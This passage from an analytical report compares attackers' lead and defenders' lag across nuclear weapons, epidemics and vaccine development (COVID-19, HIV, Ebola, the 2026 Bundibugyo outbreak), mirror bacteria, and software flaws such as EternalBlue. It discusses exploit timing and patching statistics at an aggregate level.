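Naples lost its independence in 1504, the Florentine republic fell in 1530, and Milan came under Spanish rule in 1535. Better walls might not have saved them all, since Naples had an unpopular dynasty and many of its towns opened their gates without a fight. The new fortresses mainly helped others, such as the Dutch rebels of the 1570s, whose towns held up Spanish armies for months at a time. European defenders did catch up over the century, but several of the states that first faced the guns had already fallen.

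### Nuclear weapons

Nuclear weapons are the strongest evidence that a matching defense does not always come. The United States bombed Hiroshima on August 6, 1945, and Japan announced its surrender nine days later. In the 81 years since, no country has found a way to protect its cities from a large nuclear attack. The Soviet Union ended the American monopoly in 1949 by building its own bomb, but that bomb could not block an American nuclear attack on Moscow.

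Missile defense works fairly well against shorter-range missiles with ordinary warheads. In June 2025 Iran fired about 550 ballistic missiles at Israel in 12 days. By Israeli accounts, the defenders stopped 80–90% of those they tried to intercept, and about 30 people in Israel died. If each missile had carried a nuclear warhead, the same interception rate would not have prevented a catastrophe.

Missiles that can cross an ocean are harder to stop. The United States has 44 interceptors in Alaska and California that are meant to hit a warhead in space, and they have succeeded in a little over half of their tests. If the defenders fire four at each incoming missile, they can engage 11. If each interceptor had an independent 55% chance of a hit, the system would stop about 96% of missiles, but at least one of the 11 would still have a 37% chance of getting through. Real interceptors would probably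 do worse, because a flaw in one is likely to be in the others and because light decoys travel through space as fast as a warhead.

So as of 2026, the system might stop a few missiles from North Korea. Russia has well over 1,000 warheads on long-range missiles, so 44 interceptors would make almost no difference against them. The United States plans to add interceptors in orbit under a program called Golden Dome, which could hit a missile while its engine is still burning and before it releases decoys. But satellites in low orbit keep moving, so only a small fraction would be near a launch site at any moment. An enemy that launched many missiles at once from one area could force the United States to buy a very large number of satellites for each missile.

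Nuclear states have managed to protect their own nuclear weapons by putting missiles in concrete silos and in submarines that are very hard to find. Gray judges that from the mid-1960s at the latest, neither superpower could plausibly have disarmed the other with a surprise attack. Each could therefore be sure that the other would strike back. This deterrence may well be why no nuclear war has happened.

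Deterrence works by influencing an attacker's decision to strike, so it needs an attacker who can be identified, has something to lose and controls the weapons. Unlike a vaccine or a bastion, it doesn't blunt an attack that has already begun. On September 26, 1983, Soviet satellites wrongly signaled that five American missiles were on their way. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, guessed that it was a false alarm and told his superiors so. If Soviet leaders had believed the warning and fired, American deterrence would have failed and no shield would have stopped their missiles.

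While deterrence holds, a city that nobody attacks is as safe as one with a working defense. Deterrence can therefore substitute for defense, possibly very well, but it can fail all at once. Faith in deterrence can also make surprise more likely. Meneses Ciuffardi reports Betts's concern that theories of deterrence hinder attempts to avoid surprise, and O'Rourke describes how leaders who think an attack would be crazy tend to discount signs that one is coming.

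Treaties also substitute for defense, though they can reduce the damage if deterrence fails. The world had about 70,000 nuclear warheads in 1986 and has roughly 12,000 today, partly because Washington and Moscow agreed to cuts. One of their most important agreements, the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, limited each side's missile defenses because both feared that a shield would push the other to build more missiles to overwhelm it. The United States left that treaty in 2002. New START, the last treaty that capped the two countries' long-range nuclear forces, expired in February 2026.

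## How long have vaccines and treatments taken, and what did the wait cost?

Smallpox struck Mexico in 1520, and a vaccine arrived 284 years later. The English doctor Edward Jenner tested the first smallpox vaccine in 1796, and a Spanish expedition carried it to Mexico in 1804. By then, epidemics had killed most of the native population.

Recent lags have been much shorter. The table covers vaccines and treatments but leaves out stopgaps such as quarantine. It measures each lag from when doctors or officials recognized the outbreak, although the first infections always came earlier. HIV, the virus that causes AIDS, had been spreading for decades before anyone noticed.

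| Epidemic | Recognition | First effective vaccine or treatment | Wide use | Where the epidemic stood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Influenza, 1957 | April 1957 | Vaccine, August 1957 | Only partial, United States, late 1957 | US cases peaked in October |
| Influenza, 2009 | April 2009 | Existing antiviral drugs at once; vaccine, September 2009 | Rich countries, November–December 2009 | US cases peaked in late October |
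| HIV | June 1981 | One weak drug, 1987; drug combinations, 1996 | Rich countries, 1996–97; half of all patients worldwide, about 2017 | Several million dead and about 20 million living with the virus by 1996 |
| Ebola, West Africa | March 2014 | Vaccine shown to work, July 2015 | The next large outbreak, 2018–20 | About 97% of the 28,600 cases had already happened by July 2015 |
| COVID-19 | December 2019 | Steroid treatment, June 2020; vaccine, December 2020 | Rich countries, mid-2021; poorest countries, never fully | About 6 million dead at the first vaccination, 18 million a year later |

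The 1957 flu vaccine came quickly. In April the American virologist Maurice Hilleman read a newspaper report about a huge flu outbreak in Hong Kong. He obtained a sample through the military and found that almost nobody had antibodies against the new virus. Manufacturers were working on a vaccine by late May, and the first doses were ready in August. But the American epidemic peaked in October, before most people could get a dose. The vaccine also protected only some of those who got it.

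The wait for a flu vaccine was slightly longer in 2009 than in 1957. The virus grew poorly in eggs, and regulators asked for more testing. American officials had hoped for over 100 million doses by the end of October and got fewer than 30 million. Borse and colleagues (2013), in *Effects of Vaccine Program against Pandemic Influenza A(H1N1) Virus*, estimated that the vaccine prevented 200–500 deaths in the United States, where the pandemic killed about 12,500 people. The virus was fairly mild, so the delay did far less harm than it might have.

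HIV still has no vaccine after 45 years, and its treatment had the largest gap between invention and delivery. The first drug, AZT, came in 1987, but the virus soon became resistant to it. In 1996 doctors found that three drugs taken together could suppress the virus for years, and American AIDS deaths fell by almost half in a year. The drugs cost over $10,000 per patient per year, far more than most African patients or governments could pay. Worldwide, AIDS deaths kept rising until about 2004, and well over ten million people died of AIDS in the decade after the three-drug treatment was found.

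The Ebola vaccine, by contrast, existed long before the epidemic. Canadian government scientists showed in 2005 that it protected monkeys, but nobody paid for human trials until the virus was killing thousands of people in West Africa. Researchers began a large trial in Guinea about a year after the outbreak was recognized. By the time they had results, health workers had nearly ended the epidemic by isolating patients, tracing contacts and burying the dead safely.

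### From genome to vaccination

Scientists published the genome of the COVID-19 virus on January 10, 2020. Vaccine designers could start that day because they didn't need a sample of the virus.

| Step | Date | Days after the genome |
|---|---|---|
| Moderna settles on its vaccine's design | January 13, 2020 | 3 |
| Moderna's vaccine goes into the first volunteer | March 16, 2020 | 66 |
| Moderna and Pfizer each start a large trial | July 27, 2020 | 199 |
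| Pfizer announces that its vaccine works | November 9, 2020 | 304 |
| Britain gives the first shot outside a trial | December 8, 2020 | 333 |
| COVAX, the scheme for sharing vaccines, makes its first delivery, to Ghana | February 24, 2021 | 411 |
| Low-income countries have fully vaccinated under 4% of their people | December 8, 2021 | 698 |

(China and Russia had started vaccinating some groups before December 8, but with vaccines that had not finished their large trials.)

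Designing the vaccine took less than 1% of the 333 days. Most of the time went on testing, and much of that could not be rushed. Pfizer gave over 40,000 volunteers either the vaccine or a placebo, then waited for enough of them to fall ill to compare the two groups, which would have happened sooner in a worse epidemic. By mid-November, 170 volunteers had fallen ill, 162 of whom had received the placebo.

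Governments saved months by paying companies to make doses before anyone knew whether the vaccines worked. They would have had to throw the doses away if the trials had failed.

A treatment arrived much earlier. In June 2020, a British trial found that dexamethasone, a cheap steroid that hospitals everywhere already had, cut deaths among patients on ventilators by about a third. Doctors only had to try an existing drug on a new disease, much as German troops used existing anti-aircraft guns to stop T-34 tanks. But the drug helped only people who were already very ill.

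Most of the COVID-19 deaths came after the first vaccination. In *Global impact of the first year of COVID-19 vaccination*, Watson, Barnsley and colleagues (2022) fitted a model to excess deaths (deaths above the number expected in a normal year) in 185 countries, excluding China. Their figures imply about 6.4 million deaths before vaccination began on December 8, 2020, and 11.6 million in the year that followed. The *attacker's lead* had ended by then, but the lag continued while vaccines were being delivered. Faster delivery could not have prevented all of the later deaths, since no vaccine protects everyone.

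By the end of that year, high-income countries had fully vaccinated 69% of their people and low-income countries 3.6%. COVAX had aimed for 20% in the poorer countries it served. Rich countries bought much of the early supply, and manufacturers didn't meet their contracts with COVAX. Some doses reached poor countries close to their expiry date, which left health workers little time to use them. Watson and colleagues also mention vaccine hesitancy, which slowed vaccination in many countries. They estimate that vaccines would have prevented 45% more deaths in low-income countries if each country had vaccinated 20% of its people, and more than twice as many if each had vaccinated 40%.

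### The years before 2020

Most of the work came before the 333 days. The Moderna and Pfizer-BioNTech vaccines use messenger RNA (mRNA), a molecule that carries instructions for making a protein, to get the body's cells to make a harmless piece of the virus. In 2005 Katalin Karikó and Drew Weissman showed how to alter RNA so that it didn't set off a damaging immune reaction. Other researchers spent years developing tiny fat particles to carry RNA into cells, and by 2018 a drug for a rare nerve disease used them.

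SARS broke out in 2002 and MERS in 2012. Research on these two earlier coronaviruses pointed to the spike, the protein they use to enter cells, as a target. By 2017 a group of American scientists had found a way to hold the spike in the shape that antibodies need to recognize. Oxford researchers had also tested a MERS vaccine on people before COVID-19, using the same method they would use for their COVID-19 vaccine.

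The COVID-19 vaccine took 333 days to make, but it targeted a new member of a known virus family and drew on about 15 years of relevant research. That makes 333 days a poor forecast for an unfamiliar kind of pathogen. COVID-19 was also an easier target than HIV. Most people recover from it, so their immune systems can clearly beat the virus and a vaccine only has to prepare them. HIV changes quickly inside each patient and hides in the patient's own DNA, and almost nobody clears it unaided.

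### The cost of 232 days

*Impact of the 100 days mission for vaccines on COVID-19* (Barnsley, Olivera Mesa and colleagues, 2024) estimated how many deaths would have been prevented if vaccination had begun 100 days after the virus's genome was published. Vaccination would then have started on April 20, 2020, which was 232 days before it did.

They first used excess deaths in 180 countries, again without China, to estimate how many people an infected person in each country would have infected at each point in the pandemic if nobody had been immune. This number goes down when people stay home and up when they go out. Then they simulated the pandemic again with vaccination starting 232 days earlier. Each country, including the poor countries that had started late, vaccinated at its actual pace.

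In the basic version, countries keep all their restrictions for exactly as long as they really did. The other two versions let countries reopen once they have vaccinated most of the people at risk. The figures are millions of deaths prevented by the end of 2021:

| | Restrictions as in reality | Lifted over about six months, schools first | Lifted over two months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccination starts 232 days earlier | 8.33 | 7.12 | 5.76 |
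| The same, with more manufacturing and stronger health systems | 11.01 | 10.30 | 9.20 |

The 8.33 million is 57% of the deaths in the model. Spread over 232 days, it comes to about 36,000 lives per day of delay, or 25,000 if countries reopen quickly.

Barnsley and colleagues say the 11.01 million scenario is unlikely, because countries with that much vaccine would have reopened sooner. The same objection applies to the 8.33 million estimate. A government that had vaccinated its old people by the summer of 2020 would hardly have kept its schools closed the following winter. The published uncertainty range for that estimate, 7.70 to 8.68 million, reflects how well the model fits the deaths. It doesn't account for changes in people's behavior, which would change the estimate much more.

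Suppose each infected person infects 1.2 others under restrictions and 3 others without them. If restrictions stay in place, a vaccination campaign that halves transmission lowers 1.2 to 0.6, and the epidemic dies out. If everyone goes back to normal life at once, the same campaign only lowers 3 to 1.5, and the epidemic grows.

The model also assumes that factories could have made doses in April 2020 as fast as they did that December, after companies had spent most of a year preparing. And it can't predict how the virus would have evolved. Earlier vaccination might have slowed the appearance of new variants, or it might have led to the earlier appearance of one that vaccines were less effective against.

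The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), which funds vaccine development, paid for the study, though the researchers kept full control of its design. CEPI's public web page, *The 100 Days Mission*, uses 8.3 million as its headline figure. For an argument about the value of speed, 5.76 million is probably the safer figure. It is still enormous, and it comes with about 70 fewer days of restrictions in the average country.

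Lower-middle-income countries would have saved the most lives, 4.80 million of the 8.33 million. Many of them, especially India, had vaccinated few people when the Delta variant spread in 2021. High-income countries would have saved 1.33 million. They had kept restrictions in place until their vaccines arrived, which had already prevented some deaths during the wait.

Watson and colleagues estimated that without vaccines, 31.4 million people would have died in the first year of vaccination instead of 11.6 million, so vaccines prevented 19.8 million deaths. When they used officially reported deaths, which miss many people in poor countries, they estimated that vaccines prevented 14.4 million.

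Both results assume that people would have gone back to restaurants and offices in 2021 as they did, even with nobody vaccinated and far more people dying around them. Many would have stayed home, so the 19.8 million is better read as the value of vaccines plus the reopening they allowed. *Global Estimates of Lives and Life-Years Saved by COVID-19 Vaccination* (Ioannidis and colleagues, 2025) used a simpler method, assumed that the infection was less deadly, and estimated only about 2.5 million deaths prevented through 2024. All these estimates are in the millions, but the lowest and highest are too far apart to settle the difference by averaging.

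### Buying time

New Zealand closed its border in March 2020, when it had few cases, and eliminated local spread of the virus. It began vaccinating in February 2021, two months after Britain. By the end of that year, about 50 New Zealanders had died of COVID-19, or roughly 10 per million people. Britain's death rate was about 200 times as high, at more than 2,000 per million, even though it had started vaccinating earlier.

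Restrictions can therefore greatly lengthen the *survivable lag* by slowing the spread, so that fewer people have been exposed to the virus by the time the vaccine comes. Like the old port quarantines, they also work before anyone understands the disease.

But New Zealand is an island country and had warning. Most countries had thousands of undetected infections by the time they acted. Staying home is also much harder for people who need each day's earnings to buy that day's food, and Barnsley and colleagues point to lasting harm to children's education from school closures. Few governments could have maintained their strictest measures for five years, let alone the 15 that HIV patients waited for effective drugs.

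Defenders also have to use the time they gain. China kept the virus largely out for almost three years, but when it dropped its controls in December 2022, many of its oldest people had not had the booster doses they needed. Estimates of deaths over the next two months range from the official count of under 100,000 to nearly two million. German commanders had similarly wasted their early knowledge of chaff.

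Stopgaps such as restrictions can also slow the search for a vaccine, because a trial needs infections and good restrictions prevent them. In Liberia in 2015, researchers couldn't finish testing an Ebola vaccine's effectiveness because the epidemic had nearly ended. A country that controls a disease well may therefore depend on trials in places that don't.

### The 100 Days Mission in 2026

The 100 Days Mission, which the G7 governments took up in 2021, aims to have a vaccine ready for initial authorization and mass production within 100 days of recognizing a new threat. It also covers tests and treatments. If it worked, it would shorten the attacker's lead, but getting doses to people would take more time after the 100 days.

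The large COVID-19 trials alone took 105 days from their start to the first results, so a vaccine can't be ready in 100 days if it must first go through trials like these. CEPI hopes to use markers in the blood, such as antibody levels, as a quicker sign of protection. This involves some risk. In 1976 the United States rushed to vaccinate about 45 million people against a flu pandemic that never came, and the vaccine caused a rare form of paralysis in roughly one person in 100,000. That harm would have been small compared with the harm from a real pandemic, but officials have to decide whether to vaccinate before they know whether they are in one.

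The mission has been tested since May 15, 2026, when the Democratic Republic of the Congo declared an outbreak of Ebola caused by the Bundibugyo virus, a relative of the one that struck West Africa. Scientists had known about this virus since 2007, but Gavi's *Can two new vaccines help turn the tide against Bundibugyo Ebola?* explains that they thought it was rare and focused on its more common relative. That was reasonable in 2007, but it meant there was no approved vaccine for the 2026 outbreak.

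The response to the Bundibugyo emergency was much faster than the response in West Africa. In *100 days into the Bundibugyo emergency, unprecedented speed is still not enough*, Lurie and Kelland (2026), who both work for CEPI, report that the international emergency declaration came 12 days after the World Health Organization (WHO) heard of the first cases, compared with 138 days in West Africa. CEPI awarded its first contracts within two weeks. The Serum Institute of India took 14 days to make enough of an Oxford-designed vaccine for the first trials. The first volunteers received doses on day 80, but by day 100 no vaccine had been approved.

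In October researchers began Tumaini, a trial that offers vaccines to the contacts of people with confirmed infections. They started with the existing Ebola vaccine, hoping it might also protect against the related virus. On November 30, 199 days after the outbreak was declared, CEPI's *First vaccine designed for Bundibugyo ebolavirus begins efficacy testing in DRC* (2026) announced that the Oxford vaccine had joined the trial. In West Africa the equivalent step took about a year.

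The Bundibugyo Ebola epidemic had caused over 7,200 confirmed cases and 3,500 deaths by September 13, according to CEPI's *New research set to strengthen epidemic intelligence and modelling* (2026). WHO's *Ebola disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026) puts the totals on December 2 at 12,550 cases and 6,209 deaths. Over those 80 days, there were about 67 new cases and 34 deaths a day. Isolation and contact tracing may be keeping the epidemic from accelerating, though incomplete surveillance could also be hiding some growth. At this rate, about 1,000 more people will die for each extra month it takes to get a working vaccine.

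The Serum Institute has made about 620,000 doses, so doses are no longer in short supply. Researchers still have to find out whether the vaccine works. Health workers then have to reach patients' contacts, because a strategy of vaccinating contacts can't protect those who are never found. WHO reports that health workers follow up only 79–84% of known contacts each week, against a target of 95%, partly because of fighting in the area.

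Funding is also a problem. In January, the International Pandemic Preparedness Secretariat's *100 Days Mission Implementation Report* (2026) found the target "not yet achievable in many areas". Most research funding had come from a few donors, and in 2025 the United States closed both Project NextGen, its program for better vaccines, and a group of centers looking for antiviral drugs. Treatments had lost the most funding. In September, Norway and Britain together pledged up to $240 million toward CEPI's 2027–2031 plan (CEPI, 2026). A month earlier, CEPI had said it needed $128 million just to keep its Bundibugyo vaccines on schedule.

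In the International Pandemic Preparedness Secretariat's *Pandemic preparedness slipping just as global risks grow* (2026), Jimmy Rosen, who runs the antiviral research organization READDI, describes preparedness as a funding problem and not a science problem. That is mostly right for a new relative of a well-studied virus. It is too optimistic for diseases like HIV, where decades of plentiful funding have not produced a vaccine, and too simple for eastern Congo, where money alone won't make the roads safe.

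### If someone releases a disease on purpose

Natural epidemics are the best available evidence for how long a defense against a deliberate one would take. The comparison works well for the later stages, because trials, manufacturing and delivery take just as long whether the outbreak is natural or deliberate.

Natural outbreaks are a weaker guide to how a deliberate attack would start. The existing Ebola vaccine happened not to cover Bundibugyo, but an attacker could look for such a gap deliberately. New Zealand could shut its border against a disease that began abroad, but an attack might begin in several countries at once. Attackers can also try again after defenders have found a defense, as both sides in Ukraine do with drones.

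A deadlier disease could make the stopgaps fail. COVID-19 killed well under 1% of the people it infected, so nurses, farm workers and power-plant operators mostly kept working while others stayed home. If it had killed half of them, as the Bundibugyo virus did among confirmed cases, many of these workers would reasonably have refused, and a lockdown without food or electricity can't last 333 days. Even if the wait were no longer than in 2020, it could be much longer than society could survive. Good protective equipment for essential workers would help, and it doesn't depend on knowing the pathogen in advance.

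The record of actual attacks is less frightening. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had plenty of money and several trained scientists, but its attempted biological attacks in the early 1990s apparently made nobody ill. In 2001 someone mailed anthrax spores to American journalists and politicians. Five people died and 17 others fell ill, but anthrax doesn't spread from person to person, and doctors already had antibiotics that worked against it.

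These cases are few, and they are better evidence about typical attackers than about the most capable ones. The International Pandemic Preparedness Secretariat warns that AI tools for biological design could make it easier to create new or modified pathogens, though it also expects AI to speed up vaccine design. Faster design helps defenders less than it sounds, because this step took Moderna only three days in 2020. Armed forces have begun to take an interest, and the Brown University Pandemic Center's *Report Release* (2026) announced a study, with CEPI and RAND Europe, of how defense and health agencies could work together on the 100 Days Mission.

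### Mirror bacteria

Scientists doubt that any defense against mirror bacteria would be good enough, and have asked each other not to make them. Many of the molecules in living things could exist in two mirror-image forms, like a pair of gloves, but life on Earth almost always uses only one. Its proteins are built from left-handed parts and its DNA from right-handed ones. A mirror bacterium would be built from the opposite forms.

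CNRS Le journal's *Alerte à la biologie miroir* describes a warning that 38 scientists published in *Science* in December 2024 about mirror bacteria, whose molecules would be mirror images of those in ordinary bacteria. Immune systems recognize germs largely by the shape of their molecules and destroy them with enzymes that fit those shapes. Much of the immune response in people, animals and plants might therefore fail against mirror bacteria. The viruses and microbes that keep ordinary bacteria in check probably could not infect or digest mirror ones, which might then spread through soil and water with few enemies.

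Some antibiotics should still work against such a bacterium, and chemists could make mirror versions of others. But nobody can give antibiotics to every forest and wild animal. Once the bacterium had settled in the soil of several continents, a later drug could treat patients but couldn't remove it from the soil. The scientists were in effect arguing that the longest survivable lag might be close to zero.

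The people who want to prevent the creation of mirror bacteria may be wrong about the danger. The bacteria might struggle to find food because many nutrients have the wrong handedness for them, though some nutrients have no handedness. Parts of the immune system might also cope better than expected. Researchers can test some of this safely with individual mirror molecules, but a full test would require building the organism.

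Restraint requires fairly little sacrifice here because nobody has a mirror bacterium yet and no industry depends on one. Several signatories of the warning had been interested in making mirror cells, and one of them, Kate Adamala, gave up a project to do so. The synthetic biologist John Glass says that "pretty much everyone agrees" that making mirror life would be a very bad idea. Cara (2026), in *How Seriously Should We Take The Threat of Mirror Life?*, reports that some of the scientists who think mirror bacteria will become possible want to ban or heavily restrict the research.

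The disagreement is about where research should stop. Mirror molecules are not alive and can't spread, and they could make good medicines, partly because the body breaks them down slowly. But a chemist who learns to make larger and larger mirror molecules is also making the parts of a mirror cell. Ireland (2026) finds in *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* that preventing mirror life is proving harder than one might expect, even while it remains hypothetical.

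## How long do software flaws stay open to attack?

Attackers often succeed with flaws that have had a patch for months or years, even though patches need no clinical trials or factories. On May 12, 2017, a malicious program called WannaCry began copying itself from one Windows computer to another, locking the owners' files and demanding $300 to unlock them. It reached more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries, although Microsoft had released a patch two months earlier.

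### One flaw from beginning to end

Alexopoulos, Brack and colleagues (2022), in *How Long Do Vulnerabilities Live in the Code?*, describe a flaw's life through five events. A programmer introduces the flaw, someone finds it, the public learns of it, the developer releases a fix, and finally every affected machine has the fix. The order can vary. The flaw behind WannaCry was in Windows for more than 15 years before Microsoft fixed it:

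| Event | Date | Distance from the patch |
|---|---|---|
| Windows XP goes on sale with the flaw in it | October 2001 | Over 15 years before |
| The US National Security Agency (NSA) has an exploit, EternalBlue | By about 2012, according to press reports | About 5 years before |
| Microsoft releases the patch | March 14, 2017 | 0 |
| A group called the Shadow Brokers publishes the stolen exploit | April 14, 2017 | 31 days after |
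| WannaCry spreads | May 12, 2017 | 59 days after |
| NotPetya, a more destructive program, uses the same exploit | June 27, 2017 | 105 days after |
| Every affected machine has the patch | Probably never | |

The NSA reportedly warned Microsoft only after learning that someone had stolen the exploit.

WannaCry disrupted about a third of England's hospital trusts, which cancelled an estimated 19,000 appointments. The health service's technology agency had told them in March and April to install the patch. Most of the infected computers worldwide ran Windows 7, which Microsoft still supported. The outbreak slowed that day largely because a British researcher, Marcus Hutchins, noticed that the program tried to contact an unregistered web address before it spread. He registered the address, and WannaCry was programmed to stop if it got an answer.

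The *time-to-exploit* for this flaw depends on what counts as the first attack. WannaCry struck 59 days after the patch, but other criminals had begun using EternalBlue within days of its publication. If the NSA's spying counts, the first attack came about five years before the patch.

Fifteen years is unusually long, but flaws often last for years. Alexopoulos and colleagues examined 5,914 flaws in 11 open-source projects and estimated that they had stayed in the code for about four years on average. The average was roughly two years for Chromium, the code behind Google's browser, and seven for OpenSSL, which encrypts much of the web's traffic. The lifetimes roughly follow an exponential distribution, so a flaw that has lasted five years is about as likely to be removed in the next year as a new one. With a four-year average, about 8% would last more than ten years. The study could include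 only flaws that somebody had found, so those still in the code may be older.

### How long attackers can keep a flaw secret

In *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, Ablon and Bogart (2017) studied a rare set of data from the attacker's side, 207 exploits that a private research group had collected between 2002 and 2016. They calculated lifespans for 127 of them. The flaws stayed out of public view for an average of 6.9 years after the group found them. A quarter became public within 1.5 years, and another quarter lasted more than 9.5 years.

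Many of the flaws were still secret when the study ended, so nobody knew their full lifespan. Ablon and Bogart counted them the way medical researchers count patients who are still alive at the end of a trial. A flaw that had stayed secret for eight years, for example, counted as lasting at least eight. The median of about five years comes fairly directly from the data, but the average of 6.9 years also depends on an assumption about how much longer the remaining flaws would stay secret.

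The group typically needed 22 days to turn a flaw into a working exploit. In a typical year, outsiders found and disclosed 5.7% of the flaws in the group's stock. The lifespan figures exclude 13 "immortal" flaws in products whose makers had stopped issuing patches.

These results may apply only to similar collections, since a group that sells to governments has good reason to look for flaws that others will miss. They also predate the AI models that now search for flaws, and those models could make it much harder to keep a flaw secret.

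### An average of minus seven days

Attackers can use a published flaw on any machine without the patch, so most don't need a secret one. Mandiant, a Google company that investigates break-ins, tracks how soon attackers use the flaws they exploit. Its average time-to-exploit was 63 days in 2018, −1 day in 2024 and an estimated −7 days in 2025, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*. SC Media's *Threat actors exploit zero days within 5 days, says Google’s Mandiant* gives averages of 32 days for 2021–22 and five for 2023, but lists the 63-day average for 2018 and 2019 combined.

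Attackers often strike before a patch exists, but the average time from patch to first attack doesn't show how often. Kutscher (2026), in *M-Trends 2026*, takes the latest average to mean that they do so routinely. However, the average can be negative even when most first attacks come after the patch. Suppose attackers first use four flaws 40 days before the patch and six flaws 15 days after it. The average is −7 days, yet anyone who installs patches within two weeks has closed six of the ten flaws before the first attack. The average can also be positive when most first attacks come before the patch. In 2023, when Mandiant's average was still positive, about 70% of the 138 flaws it studied were zero-days.

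A patch is also useful after the first attack, because other attackers usually follow. Help Net Security reports that at least two groups used a flaw in Microsoft's SharePoint software before the patch came out in July 2025, and three more used it afterwards.

The dates are uncertain too. CPO Magazine's *Mandiant* notes that victims often don't disclose when an attack began, or give only the month or quarter. Kutscher describes intruders who stay hidden for nearly 400 days, while many organizations keep their activity records for only 90, so investigators can't find out when the intrusion started. When early attacks are missing from the data, attackers look slower than they are.

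Other trackers report very different figures. *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) uses VulnCheck's list of exploited flaws, and *The vulnerability that gets you is eight months old* (Heaton, 2026) uses a similar list kept by the US government. *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports on data from the security firm Rapid7.

| Figures from | What they measure | Result |
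|---|---|---|
| Mandiant, 2025 | From patch to first attack, average | −7 days |
| VulnCheck, first half of 2026 | From publication of the flaw to first evidence of attack, median | 80 days |
| US government list | From publication to confirmed exploitation, median | 242 days |
| Rapid7, third quarter of 2026 | Share of exploitation that starts within a week of disclosure | 71% |

The 242-day figure is probably much too high. The government publishes the date it added a flaw to its list, which can be long after the first attack, and the list only began in late 2021. A flaw that attackers had been using since 2015 could therefore appear to have taken them six years to exploit. Rapid7's 71% and VulnCheck's 80 days can't describe the same set of flaws, because if 71% of attacks started within a week, the median would be under a week.

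VulnCheck's figures are the most useful because they show how much the time to first attack varies. In the first half of 2026, attackers used 23% of the flaws on or before the day of publication, when even the fastest patching would have come too late. But more than half of the first known attacks came over two months after publication, leaving plenty of time to install a patch.

### Why recent years look faster

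Even with perfect dates, the most recent flaws would seem to come under attack fastest. Suppose three flaws become public every January 1. Attackers first use one that day, one after 100 days and one after 1,000 days, and these delays never change. At the end of 2026, the average known delay would be 367 days for the flaws of 2024 but only 50 for those of 2025 and 2026, because the third flaw from each of those two years hasn't been attacked yet. An analyst might conclude that attackers had become seven times faster.

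This problem affects the Zero Day Clock, a website well known for showing a sharp fall in time-to-exploit. Resilient Cyber reported the site's median as 771 days for 2018 and 84 days for 2021. By the time Brian Martin, who works on a competing database called VulnDB, criticized the site in jericho.blog's *Zero Day Clock*, it showed a fall from 2.3 years to 1.6 days in eight years.

Martin found two conflicting definitions on the site. One measured the time until a confirmed attack, and the other the time until an exploit became available. Attackers may not use an available exploit for months, or may never use it.

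The starting dates were also unreliable. The site used the day a flaw entered the main public catalog, which can be long after the flaw became public. In one extreme case, a flaw that became public in 1983 got its catalog number in 1999. Suppose a researcher describes a flaw online in January, attackers use it in February, and the catalog lists it in March. The catalog date makes this look like a zero-day attack, even though defenders had a month's warning. Martin suspected that many of the site's zero-days were mislabeled in this way, since the site counted 320 for 2024 and VulnDB had only 89.

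Few organizations were systematically recording attacks in 2018, so the early data are also patchy. Martin thought the chart mostly reflected skewed data, but couldn't prove it without the site's raw records. Another weakness is that the Zero Day Clock, according to an early description of its method, fitted an exponential curve to the yearly medians. Once such a curve slopes downward, it predicts ever shorter times, whatever made the early figures high.

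The Zero Day Clock has since dealt with some of these problems. A version with data to September 2026 compares how often each year's flaws are attacked by following every flaw for the same length of time, 90 days. It also warns that exploitation records from before 2021 aren't comparable with later ones.

In a similar like-for-like comparison, Garrity counts about 200 flaws published in the first half of 2026 that were attacked within 31 days, and describes this as in line with 2024 and 2025. Attackers have probably become faster since 2018, but these counts show no sharp recent drop in the time they take to attack a flaw.

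### When the exploit comes before the patch

Microsoft's customers had a month to install the patch before the Shadow Brokers published EternalBlue. Kenna Security's *Prioritization to Prediction, Volume 7* (2021) found that exploitation started an average of 98 days earlier when exploit code came out before the patch. The research firm Cyentia did the analysis, using Kenna's records from nearly 500 organizations and data on attacks.

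Cyentia found no sign that publishing exploit code early pushes defenders to act, although some researchers defend the practice on those grounds. Organizations took an average of 63 days to fix flaws whose exploit code came first and 53 days to fix the others. Security companies were also slower to release signatures for detecting attacks on flaws with early exploit code.

An earlier edition of the study put the difference at 47 days rather than 98, and Cyentia explains that the gap widens the longer one tracks the flaws. Early publication may not explain the whole gap, because the two groups of flaws may also differ in other ways. Researchers might write exploits sooner for flaws that are easy to use, and attackers would favor those flaws anyway.

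Published exploit code can speed up attacks even when a patch exists. *Attackers weaponise public research within minutes* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports CrowdStrike's finding that attackers used 91% of flaws with public exploit code within 48 hours, and one within 35 minutes. The 91% figure probably covers only flaws that attackers exploited at all. In Cyentia's older data, only about one in five flaws with published code showed any exploitation.

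### How quickly people install patches

Verizon's 2026 study of data breaches found that patching had slowed. CyberScoop's *Attackers hit vulnerabilities hard last year* reports that the median time to fully patch a flaw was 43 days, up from 32 the year before. The more than 13,000 organizations in the study fully fixed only 26% of the vulnerabilities on the US government's list of exploited flaws, down from 38%.

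Defenders don't seem to have become less diligent. The median number of listed flaws an organization had to patch rose from 11 to 16. Both 38% of 11 and 26% of 16 are about four, so a typical organization may have fully fixed about the same number each year. This estimate is rough because it multiplies a median by an overall percentage.

Abbasi's *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR* gives the same explanation. Abbasi works for Qualys, a security firm that supplied Verizon with data on individual machines. If one flaw affects 1,000 computers, Qualys counts 1,000 cases. Its count of cases involving exploited flaws rose from 68.7 million to 527.3 million in four years, though some of that growth may have come from Qualys monitoring more machines. Four weeks after the government listed a flaw, 35% of the cases were still open, up from 27% a year earlier. Abbasi concludes that only automated patching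 can close the gap. Qualys sells security software, so it has an interest in that conclusion, but its data do suggest that the workload has grown beyond what staff can handle.

Qualys also reports a median of nine days from detecting a case to closing it. This is compatible with Verizon's 43 days, because a company may patch most of its computers in a week and then spend a month on the last few. Times to closure leave out cases that nobody closes. If a company fixes five flaws in five days each and never fixes another five, its average time to fix is still five days. Empirical Security's *Remediation Half‑Life* therefore recommends measuring how long it takes to fix half of all open flaws. In older data from more than 500 firms, this took 159 days for flaws of every kind, including many that no attacker was using. *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody’s Finds* (Poireault,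 2026) reports a median of 87 days for exploited flaws.

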